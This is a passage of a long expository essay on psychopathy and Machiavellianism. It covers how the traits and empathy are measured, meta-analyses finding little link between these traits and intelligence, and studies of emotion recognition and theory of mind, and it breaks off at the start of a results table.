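# What psychopathy, Machiavellianism and intelligence show about moral reasoning without empathy

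## The traits, the kinds of empathy and how they are measured

Psychopathy and Machiavellianism are personality traits of people who use others without much regret. Psychopathy combines callousness, shallow emotion and manipulation with impulsive, antisocial behavior. Machiavellianism is a cynical, strategic outlook and a willingness to put advantage before principle. Both traits vary in degree, and psychologists measure them in students and volunteers as well as prisoners.

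People with strong forms of these traits have a reputation for being clever, good at reading others and indifferent to their suffering. If that reputation is accurate, they bear on an old question in moral philosophy about what part of morality is missing in someone who reasons well but does not feel for others. Some philosophers hold that moral judgment grows out of feeling, and they would expect such a person to lack nearly all of it. Others think it depends mostly on reason and would expect the loss to be small. Psychopathy looks like a natural experiment on this question, but only if the people researchers call psychopathic do reason well and do lack feeling. Checking those two assumptions starts with how the traits and empathy are measured.

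### From "moral insanity" to the PCL-R

Physicians recognized that feeling could be disordered while understanding stayed intact long before the modern diagnosis of psychopathy. In 1801 the French physician Philippe Pinel described *manie sans délire*, mania without delusion. According to *Moral insanity and psychological disorder*, a history of early psychiatry, his patients showed violent fury but no change in their understanding. James Prichard, a physician in Bristol, introduced the term "moral insanity" in 1835. He defined it as a "morbid perversion of the feelings, affection and active powers" without any false belief, in a passage reprinted in *The History of Psychiatry in Bristol*. He included people full of unprovoked malice and people whose only symptom was stealing. His category was broader than the modern concept, partly because "moral" then covered emotion and character in general.

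The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley set out the modern description of psychopathy in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), a book of case studies. His patients were charming people who lied, let others down and wrecked their own prospects with little foresight. Several would have been in serious trouble with the law if their families had not covered for them. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld point out in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (2016) that Cleckley considered a pronounced lack of moral sense a hallmark of the condition. His prototype did not include extreme cruelty.

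Robert Hare, a Canadian psychologist who worked in prisons, turned this picture into a rating instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained rater interviews the person, typically for 90 minutes, reads the files and scores each of 20 items from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 40. The usual North American cut-off for psychopathy is 30. The items fall into two moderately correlated groups, called factors. *The Relation Between Self-Reported Psychopathic Traits and Distorted Response Styles* (Ray, Hall and colleagues, 2013) lists what each contains. Factor 1 covers interpersonal and affective traits: superficial charm, narcissism, deceit, lack of empathy and remorse, blaming others, and shallow emotion. Factor 2 covers an impulsive lifestyle and antisocial behavior: irresponsibility, proneness to boredom, living off other people, lack of a coherent life plan, aggression, and a criminal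 career that starts early and includes many kinds of crime.

A person can score zero on five items, including lack of empathy, and still reach the cut-off of 30 with full marks on the other fifteen. This matters for the philosophical question because a psychopath in the technical sense might therefore have ordinary empathy, and nobody seems to know how often that happens. Researchers also disagree on whether the traits form a single syndrome or are separate dispositions that sometimes occur together.

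Antisocial personality disorder is a psychiatric diagnosis based largely on conduct. *Executive functions in psychopathy* explains that most people diagnosed with psychopathy also meet the criteria for this disorder, but many people with the disorder are not psychopathic. Clinicians also distinguish primary psychopathy, a callous form with little anxiety, from secondary psychopathy, an impulsive and often anxious form. These types resemble Factors 1 and 2 but are not the same, since offenders of either type tend to score high on both factors.

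### Asking people about themselves

The PCL-R is slow, and it needs files that rarely exist outside institutions. Most research on the general population therefore relies on questionnaires.

| Measure | Form | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| PCL-R | 20 items; a trained rater uses an interview and files | Total, Factor 1, Factor 2 |
| Psychopathic Personality Inventory (PPI) | Self-report; 187 items, or 154 in the revised version | Fearless dominance, self-centered impulsivity, coldheartedness |
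| Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale | Self-report; 26 items | Primary and secondary psychopathy |
| Self-Report Psychopathy Scale (SRP) | Self-report; several versions, one with 62 items | Four scales that follow the structure of the PCL-R |

These questionnaires overlap less than their names suggest. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types*, a meta-analysis, cites correlations of 0.19 to 0.79 between their total scores. Agreement with the PCL-R is moderate for total scores, at 0.29 to 0.44, and somewhat better for Factor 2. It is worst for Factor 1, the callous core that interests philosophers most. In some studies, questionnaire and clinical scores for those traits shared less than 3% of their variance. Ratings by people who know the person do not settle which instrument is right. *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype‐based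 informant ratings of triarchic psychopathy traits* gives their correlations with self-ratings as roughly 0.23 to 0.62.

People who lie habitually may also lie on psychopathy questionnaires. Ray and colleagues tested this by pooling 45 studies that had given participants both a psychopathy questionnaire (the PPI, its revision or the Levenson scale) and a scale for detecting distorted answers. Some of those scales detect people who claim improbable virtues (faking good), and others detect people who claim bizarre symptoms (faking bad). People who scored high on psychopathy were slightly less inclined to fake good, with a correlation of −0.11, and more inclined to fake bad, at 0.27. Ray and colleagues take this as reassurance about the questionnaires, but it is only partly reassuring. People who successfully hide psychopathic traits get low psychopathy scores and high scores for improbable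 virtue, which by itself pushes the correlation below zero. The result therefore doesn't remove the worry that people lie on these questionnaires when the stakes are high, as in court.

### Machiavellianism and the doubt about its scales

Research on Machiavellianism began outside the clinic. After the Second World War, the psychologist Richard Christie wanted to study manipulators such as political ideologues. He found plenty of work on their followers but little on the leaders except psychiatric writing. He and Florence Geis published 38 studies of the trait in 1970. Their questionnaire, the Mach-IV, was inspired by Machiavelli's *The Prince*. According to *Measurement invariance tests of revisions to archaically worded items*, its 20 statements are grouped into tactics, views of human nature and morals. One item, quoted in *Political Hearts of Darkness*, recommends telling people what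 they want to hear. Another advises against giving one's real reasons unless that is useful. Respondents rate how much they agree with each statement, so a high score indicates a cynical attitude. The scale does not test whether they are good at manipulating people.

Psychologists now often study Machiavellianism together with psychopathy and narcissism as the "dark triad". In theory, Machiavellianism and psychopathy are nearly opposite in one respect, because Machiavellian people plan ahead and wait while psychopathic people take what is immediately available. Early studies also found differences between the two traits. Skinner's *Personality Correlates of Machiavellianism* lists studies from the 1960s and 1970s in which psychopathic prisoners did not score high on Machiavellianism.

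Later questionnaire research has found considerable overlap between psychopathy and Machiavellianism. In *Measuring the dark triad*, Knitter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) cite a typical correlation of 0.58 between the two traits, compared with 0.34 and 0.38 for their correlations with narcissism. They also cite an analysis of several questionnaires in which the factors underlying the two traits shared nearly 80% of their variance. *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature*, a meta-analysis of the whole triad, questions whether the three traits are distinct enough.

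The strongest evidence against the Machiavellianism questionnaires comes from *Psychopathy and Machiavellianism* (Miller, Hyatt and colleagues, 2016). In samples of 393 online participants and 341 students, the paper compared how scores on the two traits related to other measures, such as personality ratings by acquaintances, bad experiences in childhood and psychological symptoms. The two profiles were almost identical. The paper also compared the profile of people who score high on the Machiavellianism questionnaires with 36 experts' descriptions of a typical Machiavellian's personality. These did not match, because high scorers were impulsive. This evidence suggests that the questionnaires measure something close to psychopathy and not the patient scheming described in the theory.

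One way researchers have defended the distinction between Machiavellianism and psychopathy is by writing better questions. Collison, Vize and colleagues (2018), in *Development and preliminary validation of a five factor model measure of Machiavellianism*, built a 52-item inventory that includes planning and ambition. Knitter and colleagues cite a newer dark-trait scale on which the two traits share only 18 to 24% of their variance. Most of this work uses students and online volunteers. However, Kavish, Jones and colleagues (2019) gave several Machiavellianism scales to 184 prisoners and found that the alternatives to the Mach-IV agreed only moderately with it.

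The other route is to follow people over time. Walczak, Rogoza and Jones (2026), in *The (in)distinguishability of Machiavellianism and psychopathy?*, had 317 people report on their behavior every day for 30 days. Petrova (2026), in *Psychopathy and Machiavellianism often look identical, but daily behavior suggests otherwise*, reports that the two traits overlapped by more than 70% when averaged over the month, but that their day-to-day changes overlapped by only about 16%. Scheming days tended to come before reckless ones, not after them. This is decent evidence for two kinds of behavior but weaker evidence for two kinds of person, since the same people seem to have both kinds of day. The sample also consisted mostly of young, educated Polish women, and the items for the two traits differed sharply in content (such as "I lost control of myself" for psychopathy and keeping a low profile for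 Machiavellianism).

When a study identifies "Machiavellians" by their Mach-IV scores, it is safer to read its findings as describing callous and cynical people.

### A colleague in tears

"Empathy" covers several abilities, and a person may have some without the others. Suppose Anna finds her colleague Ben crying at his desk. Their manager has just blamed him, in front of the team, for a mistake that Anna made.

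Anna sees from Ben's face that he is miserable rather than angry. This is emotion perception, the simplest part of *cognitive empathy*. She also works out that he feels humiliated and fears for his job. Psychologists often call this wider ability theory of mind, which *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* defines as competence in attributing emotions, intentions and beliefs to others. If her own mood sinks when she sees him, she has *affective empathy*, which means she feels something of what he feels. If she wants things to go better for him, she has *empathic concern*, and she can have that while staying calm. If the scene upsets her so much that she leaves the room, she feels *personal distress*, which doesn't help Ben.

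People fear that psychopathic people have only cognitive empathy, meaning that they understand what others feel without feeling for them. Anna, for example, could know exactly how shaken Ben is and choose that moment to ask him for a favor. Whether psychopathic people fit this description, or can feel for others but seldom do, is disputed.

The moral side of the scene also has parts. Anna may judge that it would be wrong to let Ben take the blame, which is a *moral judgment*. If asked why, she may give a moral reason, such as that he did nothing to deserve it, or a non-moral one, such as that the manager will find out by Friday. She may also feel *moral motivation*, a pull to own up because it is right. The last part is her conduct, whether or not she owns up. An observer could not infer the other parts from her conduct alone, because she might confess out of fear of being found out.

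Moral competence includes three of these abilities: telling right from wrong, giving moral reasons, and letting them guide what one does. Research tools mostly measure judgments and reasons. Marshall and colleagues, for example, distinguish tasks that record a person's choice in a dilemma from tasks in which people rank the considerations relevant to it. Motivation is harder to measure because researchers usually have to infer it from conduct, which can be as ambiguous as Anna's confession.

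### Reading the numbers

Most findings on these traits are reported as a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two measures go together. In this field about 0.1 is small and about 0.3 moderate. When Marshall and colleagues pooled studies of psychopathy and moral judgment, they found that psychopathy correlated 0.16 with unusual choices in dilemmas and 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of 0.16 means that about 55 of every 100 people in the upper half on psychopathy are also in the upper half for unusual choices, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. For the 0.58 correlation between Machiavellianism and psychopathy, the figure is about 70. Squaring *r* gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, which for 0.16 is under 3%. Such a link can be real, and statistically significant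 in a sample of thousands, but still be almost useless for predicting what a particular person will choose. A correlation also doesn't show which trait causes which, or whether some third factor causes both.

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, for example, combines earlier reviews with about 77,000 participants. It found a correlation of 0.284 between psychopathy and outcomes such as violent reoffending and aggression. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.233 to 0.336. The paper also gives the result as *d* = 0.592, a difference between two groups of about six tenths of a standard deviation, the usual unit of spread. But chance does not explain close to 90% of the variation among the results. With that much variation, the average may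 not describe any single study well, and the causes of the variation deserve as much attention as the average.

One cause in this case was the type of instrument, since self-report scales gave a stronger link than clinical ratings. That fits a known weakness of questionnaires, which is that people who rate both their own callousness and aggression may be frank, or negative, about themselves on both forms. *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype‐based informant ratings* describes couples with a history of violence by the man, among whom the men's self-rated psychopathy predicted the violence they admitted to but not the violence their partners reported.

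A null result means that researchers could not tell a correlation from zero. How much it shows depends on how small a correlation the study could have detected. In a study of 30 people, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with true values from about −0.36 to 0.36. Researchers need about 300 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.16, and many laboratory studies of prisoners are far smaller.

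*Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy* pools eight studies that used a clinical rating, a self-report scale and an emotional task. The overall correlation was −0.01, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.09, and the type of psychopathy measure made no significant difference. This is evidence against a moderate link across the tasks taken together. It is much weaker evidence about any single task, because the tasks ranged from naming emotions to fear conditioning and gambling, and an average can hide a real deficit on one of them.

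### Prisoners, students and findings that are partly built in

Two problems affect nearly all of this research. Prisoners and students differ in much besides psychopathy, including income, cognitive ability and other psychiatric disorders. The instruments also differ, since researchers mostly use the PCL-R in prisons and forensic hospitals and questionnaires everywhere else. When a prison study and a student study disagree, the reason may be the severity of the traits, the way they were measured or other differences between the participants. Comparing high and low scorers within one prison removes some of these differences, but the low scorers are offenders too and may share the deficit that researchers are looking for. Hardly anyone in a student sample would come near the clinical cut-off, so applying student results to severe psychopathy is an extrapolation.

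The other problem is circularity. Raters who use the PCL-R give points for lack of empathy and for past offending, so a finding that people with high totals lack empathy or have long criminal records partly repeats how they were scored. Questionnaires have a similar flaw. *Political Hearts of Darkness* quotes an SRP item, "It tortures me to see an injured animal", that could just as well appear in an empathy questionnaire, and items like it explain part of any correlation between the SRP and such questionnaires. *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a meta-analysis of empathy and the dark triad, describes one part of the Mach-IV as concerning "utilitarian morality", so a link between Mach-IV scores and a willingness to sacrifice one person for several is unsurprising.

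Researchers can reduce the circularity. For claims about crime, they can use Factor 1 scores, which leave out the items on criminal history, or count only offenses committed after the assessment. They can test claims about empathy with tasks that have right and wrong answers, or with bodily responses, instead of self-reports. But the rater who judges a prisoner's callousness for Factor 1 has usually just read the file on his crimes, so his criminal history can still influence the score.

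## Whether psychopathic and Machiavellian people are more intelligent

Psychopathic people have long had a reputation for cleverness, which is easier to check than most claims about them because intelligence tests have right and wrong answers. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* (Bate, Boduszek and colleagues, 2014) quotes a passage in which Cleckley calls the psychopath usually cleverer than the average person. He expected tests to confirm this as readily as conversation did. Novels and films took up the idea with characters such as Hannibal Lecter.

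Cleckley generalized from patients he happened to meet. Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues (2020) note in *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits* that some researchers doubt those patients were typical. The patients had families who could shield them from the law, and some may well have been better educated than the prisoners whom researchers later usually studied.

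### The evil genius and the compensator

Two popular guesses about how intelligence and exploitation are related point in opposite directions. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, call the first the "evil genius" hypothesis. It holds that intelligent people are more likely to have exploitative traits, perhaps because they suffer fewer consequences for behaving badly. A swindler has to remember which lie he told to whom and guess who is becoming suspicious. An intelligent one will get away with more, so he has less reason to stop.

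The second guess, called the compensation hypothesis, is that people manipulate others because they can't get what they want by more respectable means. For example, someone who is not good enough at his job to earn a promotion might take credit for a colleague's work.

The evil genius hypothesis predicts a positive correlation between these traits and intelligence, and the compensation hypothesis predicts a negative one. Both hypotheses are about manipulation, so the best tests of them use Machiavellianism and the interpersonal part of psychopathy, which covers charm and deceit. A negative correlation between intelligence and the impulsive and criminal part of psychopathy would be only weak evidence for the compensation hypothesis, because impulsiveness and crime would go with lower test scores even if the hypothesis were false.

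### Three meta-analyses

O'Boyle and colleagues pooled research going back to the 1960s, nearly all of it from the United States and Canada. They left out prisoners, psychiatric patients and young children because psychologists had devised the dark triad to describe the ordinary population. In *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems*, Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell (2018) objected that this may have biased the result, since Hare designed his checklist for prisoners, and they included the groups that had been left out. The published version of their preprint, *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (2019), has the same overall correlation for psychopathy. Michels (2021) conducted the largest of the three meta-analyses, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, and used stricter rules about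 which comparisons to accept.

| Meta-analysis | Data | Correlation of intelligence with psychopathy | Correlation of intelligence with Machiavellianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Boyle and colleagues | 48 samples, 10,313 people, no prisoners | Between −0.05 and 0.03 | Between −0.05 and 0.03 |
| Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues | 105 correlations, 27,094 people, prisoners included | −0.07 | Not studied |
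| Michels | Psychopathy: 152 correlations, 34,253 people. Machiavellianism: 15 correlations, 1,901 people | −0.075 | 0.024, not significant |

The three results are not independent, because the later meta-analyses reused many of the same studies. But they differ in whom they included and how they handled the data, and none found that psychopathic or Machiavellian people are unusually intelligent. The confidence interval for psychopathy in Michels's analysis runs from −0.10 to −0.05, so the negative link with intelligence is probably real and certainly small.

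Meta-analyses often overstate a link because studies that find nothing stay unpublished. Michels found no sign of that here, which is credible because almost none of the studies had set out to test the link. Researchers had mostly recorded intelligence as background information, so they had little reason to leave a null result unpublished.

For Machiavellianism the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.07. Even a value at the top of that range would be too small to matter, but the interval comes from only fifteen studies, which used a narrow selection of questionnaires. People who score high on those questionnaires seem to be cynical and impulsive, and Michels likewise sees no convincing evidence that they plan their behaviour carefully. The studies could therefore have missed a group of patient and very bright schemers. They do show that people who agree with cynical statements are about as intelligent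 as everyone else.

### How small the difference is

IQ tests are scaled to have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Suppose someone scores two standard deviations above average on psychopathy, higher than about 98% of people. With a correlation of −0.075 between psychopathy and intelligence, the best guess is that this person's intelligence is 2 × 0.075 = 0.15 standard deviations below average. That is about 2.3 IQ points, so the predicted IQ is just under 98. The difference is too small to notice in conversation, and the same person's score could easily change by that much if they took the test on another day.

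Even this small difference comes mostly from Factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial half of psychopathy. Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues found that intelligence correlated at −0.09 with Factor 2 and at practically zero (0.005) with Factor 1. The correlation with Factor 2 was stronger for verbal ability, at −0.16. Michels also found the negative relation in Factor 2 and suggests that it reflects the known links of low intelligence with crime, impulsiveness and aggression. This pattern fits badly with the compensation hypothesis, under which charming and deceitful people should have lower ability.

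The zero correlation for Factor 1 may come from two opposite correlations cancelling out. Kavish and colleagues report that the 2019 version found a correlation of 0.14 for the interpersonal traits and −0.16 for the affective ones, such as callousness and shallow emotion. The positive correlation is the best evidence for the evil genius, but it isn't strong evidence, because the analyses of separate parts of psychopathy used only six to twelve correlations each, and Michels found no relation between interpersonal traits and intelligence.

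Kavish and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a long-running study of boys from a white working-class area of London. The boys took a vocabulary test and a test of abstract patterns at age 8. Forty years later, researchers rated 292 of them on a short version of Hare's checklist. The interpersonal traits were unrelated to childhood intelligence. Callousness and the antisocial traits were associated with lower scores, with coefficients between −0.17 and −0.27. Adjusting for the father's occupation made little difference.

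These coefficients are modest, though larger than the meta-analytic average. By the same calculation as before, a man two standard deviations above average on callousness would have scored roughly five to eight points lower as a boy. If anything, the men who best fit the philosophical description, because they felt little for others, were slightly less intelligent than the rest. However, the sample is narrow, and few of the men had high psychopathy scores.

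The study also offers a little evidence about causes. Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues suggest that psychopathic traits could lower test scores indirectly, because truancy, suspension and prison cut people's education short. They also mention genes that might affect both the traits and the scores. Prison in adulthood cannot explain a low score at the age of 8, although a difficult child may already have missed some school by then.

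The results behind these averages vary a lot, and chance explains only about 17% of the differences among those that Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues pooled. The clearest possible explanation they found was sex. The correlation was −0.19 in samples of women and not significant in samples of men. They did not expect this and can only speculate about the reason. Much of the research on severe psychopathy is about men in prison, so the result for women is a reason to be careful about applying that research to everyone.

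### A correlation four times as large

One correlation in Michels's meta-analysis looks unusually strong. Michels obtained the original data from seven studies that had used some version of the Psychopathy Checklist and combined them into one file of 966 people. The correlation between psychopathy and intelligence was around −0.1 within most of the data sets, but −0.32 in the combined file. At that strength, which is no longer trivial, a person two standard deviations above average on psychopathy would have a predicted IQ nearly 10 points below average.

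Michels suggests that the separate data sets may suffer from range restriction, which shrinks a correlation when everyone in a sample scores similarly on one of the two measures. For example, height hardly predicts who plays best on a professional basketball team, because all the players are tall. If each data set covered only a narrow part of the psychopathy scale, the true relation would show up only in the combined data.

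The published figures allow a rough test of this idea. The standard correction for range restriction is

*R* = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²),

where *r* is the correlation in the narrow sample, *R* is the correlation in the wide one, and *u* is the standard deviation of the wide sample divided by that of the narrow one. To get from −0.1 to −0.32, *u* has to be about 3.4. The psychopathy scores in the combined file had a standard deviation of 8.07 points, so a typical data set would need one of about 2.4 points on a 40-point scale. About two thirds of the people in it would then lie within 2.4 points of their group's average. Groups of offenders are hardly ever that uniform. The alternative is that both psychopathy and intelligence were restricted, but then both would need to have roughly half the spread they have in the combined file, which is also a lot to ask. Michels himself notes that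 a 2016 study by Watts and colleagues corrected for range restriction and that its overall result did not change.

A more likely explanation is that combining the data sets mixed differences between people with differences between groups. The seven studies sampled very different populations, including serious juvenile offenders, women in prison, young inmates in Germany and sexual offenders held under civil commitment in Illinois. They also used different tests. Michels had to rescale scores from a shorter checklist to the 40-point scale and convert the results of two other intelligence tests into IQs. If a conversion was slightly off, it shifted all the scores in that data set in the same direction.

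Differences between groups don't have to be extreme to produce the anomaly. Suppose half of the 966 people came from an institution where the average psychopathy score was 29 and the average IQ was 87, and the other half came from one where the averages were 21 and 100. If the correlation inside each institution was only −0.1 and the overall spread of scores matched Michels's figures, the correlation across all 966 people would be −0.32, as he found. That correlation would mostly reflect which institution people were in, so it would be a poor guide to whether the more psychopathic of two inmates in the same institution was the less intelligent.

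These averages are invented, so the example shows only that mixing data sets could explain the figure. Someone with the raw data could find out whether it does by subtracting each data set's own averages before calculating the correlation. If it does, the correlation should fall back to about −0.1. Until then, the average of more than a hundred separate results is more trustworthy than the result from one combined file, as Michels also concludes.

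Michels also used the file to test whether the relation is curved, as O'Boyle and colleagues had suspected it might be, with moderately manipulative people being the most intelligent. The best curve fit only slightly better than a straight line, explaining 11.3% of the variation in IQ compared with 10.4%. This is evidence against a strong curve, but the same doubt about the file applies here, because mixing several populations could obscure one.

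### Studies that found more

Some individual studies report a link between intelligence and the dark traits. *Evil geniuses*, a news report (Dolan, 2018), describes preliminary evidence from Christopher Kowalski of the University of Western Ontario and his colleagues that more Machiavellian people tend to have higher fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Kowalski told Dolan that the group had become interested in whether questionnaires for Machiavellianism and psychopathy measure the same thing. If only one of the two is associated with better reasoning, that would be a reason to treat them as separate traits.

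The finding is plausible but needs more support. Researchers often measure fluid intelligence with non-verbal puzzles, and when Michels analyzed non-verbal tests separately, the results were much the same as for verbal and general tests.

The way universities select students could also produce a positive link between Machiavellianism and intelligence in some samples. O'Boyle and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 among students and −0.04 among other people. Universities select for both ability and diligence, so a careless applicant usually has to be bright to get in. Since people who score high on Machiavellianism questionnaires tend to be impulsive, this selection could create a small positive correlation among students even if the traits are unrelated in the population. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but it would be enough to produce a correlation as small as 0.08.

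Bate and colleagues tested whether intelligence changes how psychopathic people respond to emotional scenes. They gave 50 students the Levenson psychopathy questionnaire and an intelligence test that used abstract patterns. The students then looked at 20 neutral pictures and 20 upsetting or touching ones while electrodes on their fingers measured skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. Neither primary nor secondary psychopathy correlated significantly with intelligence or with the skin response.

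Bate and colleagues found a pattern only when they let the effect of psychopathy vary with intelligence. Among the less intelligent students, those with more primary psychopathy responded less (a coefficient of −0.56) and those with more secondary psychopathy responded more (0.80). Psychopathy was not significantly related to response among students of average or higher intelligence. Bate and colleagues suggest that brighter people with psychopathic traits may regulate their responses and so pass as normal. If so, the people most worth studying in research on empathy would be the hardest to detect.

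But a sample of 50 people is too small to support that conclusion. The coefficients describe students one standard deviation below the sample's average on the intelligence test, and in a group of this size only about eight people would normally score that low or lower. The two coefficients also have opposite signs even though primary and secondary psychopathy were correlated at 0.50, a combination that easily produces unstable estimates.

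The skin measure is also hard to see as a measure of emotional response, because it averaged the readings over all the pictures, including the neutral ones, and the result was slightly below the students' resting level. Bate and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and may not represent other groups. Their null result needs the same caution, since the correlation of 0.13 between primary psychopathy and intelligence is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.39.

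### Intelligent people with psychopathic traits

A correlation near zero means that psychopathic people's intelligence scores are spread out almost as widely as everyone else's. In the general population, about 23 people in 1,000 have an IQ above 130. If both traits follow the usual bell curve, the figure would be about 16 in 1,000 among people two standard deviations above average on psychopathy. Some psychopathic people are therefore very intelligent, and stories about them may be true, but a story about a brilliant swindler is more likely to be told than one about a swindler of ordinary ability.

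The same numbers count against a strong effect of intelligence on character in either direction. If intelligence strongly tended to make people cold and calculating, or to protect them against callousness by helping them see why others matter, the correlation would be clearly positive or clearly negative unless something offset the effect. The data are consistent with a weak protective effect, especially against callousness, but a correlation cannot show that intelligence is what protects people. A later section covers the separate question of whether intelligence keeps people with these traits from committing crimes.

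For the philosophical dispute, this means that a high psychopathy score doesn't guarantee good reasoning. The average IQ in Michels's combined dataset of mostly institutionalized people was 93, so an offender who does badly on a moral task may have trouble with the task itself. Differences in intelligence can also account for part of a small correlation, such as the 0.10 that Marshall and colleagues found between psychopathy and less developed moral reasoning. If intelligence correlated at 0.5 with moral reasoning, which is a generous assumption, its link with psychopathy would produce a correlation of about 0.04 without any moral deficit. The groups in a single small study may differ in intelligence by much more than they do on average, so researchers need to measure it every time.

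## How well they read emotions and thoughts

Someone of ordinary intelligence could still be unusually good at reading people. Many people imagine that manipulators have this skill but feel nothing for the people they read. Psychologists can test how well manipulators read others by giving them tasks with right and wrong answers.

### What a facial emotion task measures

*Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* (Künecke, Mokros and colleagues, 2018) used a typical task with German offenders and non-offenders. A neutral face appeared on a screen and, within 0.2 seconds, became angry, happy or sad, or blinked. The full expression stayed for another 0.4 seconds. Participants had to say which of the four expressions they had seen, in 304 trials with 38 different faces.

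The usual score is the percentage of right answers, which can be misleading. Someone who recognizes 60% of the faces and guesses among four options for the rest will get 70% right on average. A person who says "sad" whenever he is unsure will also do well on sad faces, even if he is no better at recognizing sadness, and badly on the others.

Most tasks also show strong, clear expressions, which are rare in everyday life. *Brain Structural Correlates of Emotion Recognition in Psychopaths* reports on a task that measured both errors and the number of steps people needed to identify an emotion. Psychopathic offenders needed more steps than healthy controls, but the number of errors did not differ significantly, so a test that only counted errors would have missed the difference.

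Many tasks require people to match a face to a word, so the score partly depends on verbal ability. *Fear and Loathing in Psychopaths* (Wilson, Juodis and Porter, 2011) pooled 22 investigations with 1,387 participants and found larger deficits for some emotions when participants had to answer verbally.

### Fear and sadness, or emotions in general

Researchers have paid special attention to fear and sadness because of a theory by the psychologist James Blair. He proposed that another person's distress normally works like a punishment. A child who hits a playmate sees him cry, finds this unpleasant and learns not to hit. Psychopathic people supposedly fail to learn this because their amygdala, a brain region involved in such learning, does not work properly. If so, they should have particular trouble reading fearful and sad faces. Künecke and colleagues note that the theory can also explain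 trouble reading happy faces, since these serve as rewards, which makes the theory harder to refute.

The first meta-analyses gave the theory mixed support. According to Künecke and colleagues, Marsh and Blair found that antisocial people were worse at recognizing fear and sadness, but that psychopathic and other antisocial people did not differ. Wilson and colleagues found weak deficits for fear, happiness and sadness. *Not just fear and sadness* (2012), by Dawel, O'Kearney and colleagues, pooled 26 studies with 1,376 participants and found deficits in recognizing emotion from both faces and voices. For faces, the deficits included happiness and surprise, so by 2012 a problem limited to fear and sadness already looked unlikely.

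A general deficit in recognizing emotions can look like a specific one. Nearly everyone recognizes a broad smile, so scores for happy faces bunch near the maximum and leave little room for a difference between groups. Fear is harder to recognize, so a general weakness will show up there first. Marsh and Blair concluded, however, that difficulty alone did not account for the fear deficit. Researchers can also mistake a general deficit for a specific one by testing each emotion separately. In *Brain Structural Correlates of Emotion Recognition in Psychopaths*, the groups differed significantly on sad, happy and fearful faces but not on disgusted ones. However, the difference for disgust was also large, and the test of whether the deficit varied by emotion was nowhere near significant (*p* = 0.91).

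The newest meta-analysis, *The effects of psychopathy on facial emotion recognition* (2025), covers 13 studies of adults. People with high psychopathy scores were worse at identifying emotions from faces than those with low scores, by 0.24 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.41). At that difference, a randomly chosen person from the low-scoring group would do better than one from the high-scoring group about 57% of the time. Eleven of the 13 studies used offenders or forensic patients, but the average psychopathy score in the "high" groups was often below the clinical cut-off.

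The review says the impairment extends across positive and negative emotions, but its single pooled figure cannot show that, because a large deficit for fear and none for happiness could produce the same average. Other evidence is mixed. *Emotion Recognition Deficits in Children and Adolescents with Psychopathic Traits*, a systematic review, reports pervasive deficits but singles out distress emotions such as fear. *Difficulties in facial emotion recognition* mentions a university sample in which people with high psychopathic traits were better at recognizing fear. The evidence best fits a small general deficit, perhaps somewhat larger for fear.

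Individual studies disagree a lot. In one by Barwiński, described in the 2025 meta-analysis, 78 male offenders took a facial emotion test. Those with low psychopathy scores got 71% right, the middle group 60% and the high group 50%. But Glass and Newman compared 50 high-scoring with 61 low-scoring prisoners and found no difference. Ferreira-Nascimento, Freire and Prata (2025), in *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role*, also call the literature mixed on whether psychopathy goes with poor cognitive empathy, which researchers typically measure with emotion recognition tasks. A small deficit is still possible, because in a small study chance can hide one or make it look much larger than it is.

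### Emotion recognition or general ability

People who score low on an emotion task may simply be worse at tests. Olderbak, Mokros and colleagues tested this in *Psychopathic men: Deficits in general mental ability, not emotion perception* (2018). They gave 339 men from inside and outside prison three emotion perception tasks, which is more reliable than using one. The more psychopathic men did worse, but differences in general mental ability accounted for the whole deficit. Separate analyses of prisoners and other men led to the same conclusion.

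This is the best single study of the question, but its result may not apply to every sample. The deficit of 0.24 standard deviations in the 2025 meta-analysis corresponds to a correlation of about −0.12. Psychopathy correlates with intelligence at only about −0.075 on average. If intelligence correlated with emotion recognition at 0.5, it would account for a correlation of about −0.04, or a third of the deficit. For intelligence to account for all of it, its correlation with psychopathy would have to be about −0.24. Some samples have a correlation that strong, especially if they mix prisoners with other people, but most apparently don't.

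The reason people misread fear matters for Blair's theory. If they misread it because they do poorly on mental tasks of all kinds, that doesn't mean they have a specific problem with recognizing suffering.

### Working out what people think

Theory-of-mind tasks test how well people infer thoughts and intentions as well as feelings. In a false-belief story, for example, Tom puts his sandwich in the fridge, and Mia moves it to a cupboard while he is out. The participant must say where Tom will look for it. Adults find this easy, so researchers usually give them harder tasks. In a faux pas task, a character in a story makes an awkward remark, such as criticizing a vase to the friend who gave it to her, and the participant must notice the blunder. Other tasks use film scenes of people talking, or triangles that move as if they had intentions.

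*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, a meta-analysis by Song and colleagues, pooled 142 results from 42 studies with 7,463 participants. It left out tasks that only required naming basic facial expressions, so it is largely a separate test from the ones above. A negative correlation means that more psychopathic people did worse.

| Results included | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
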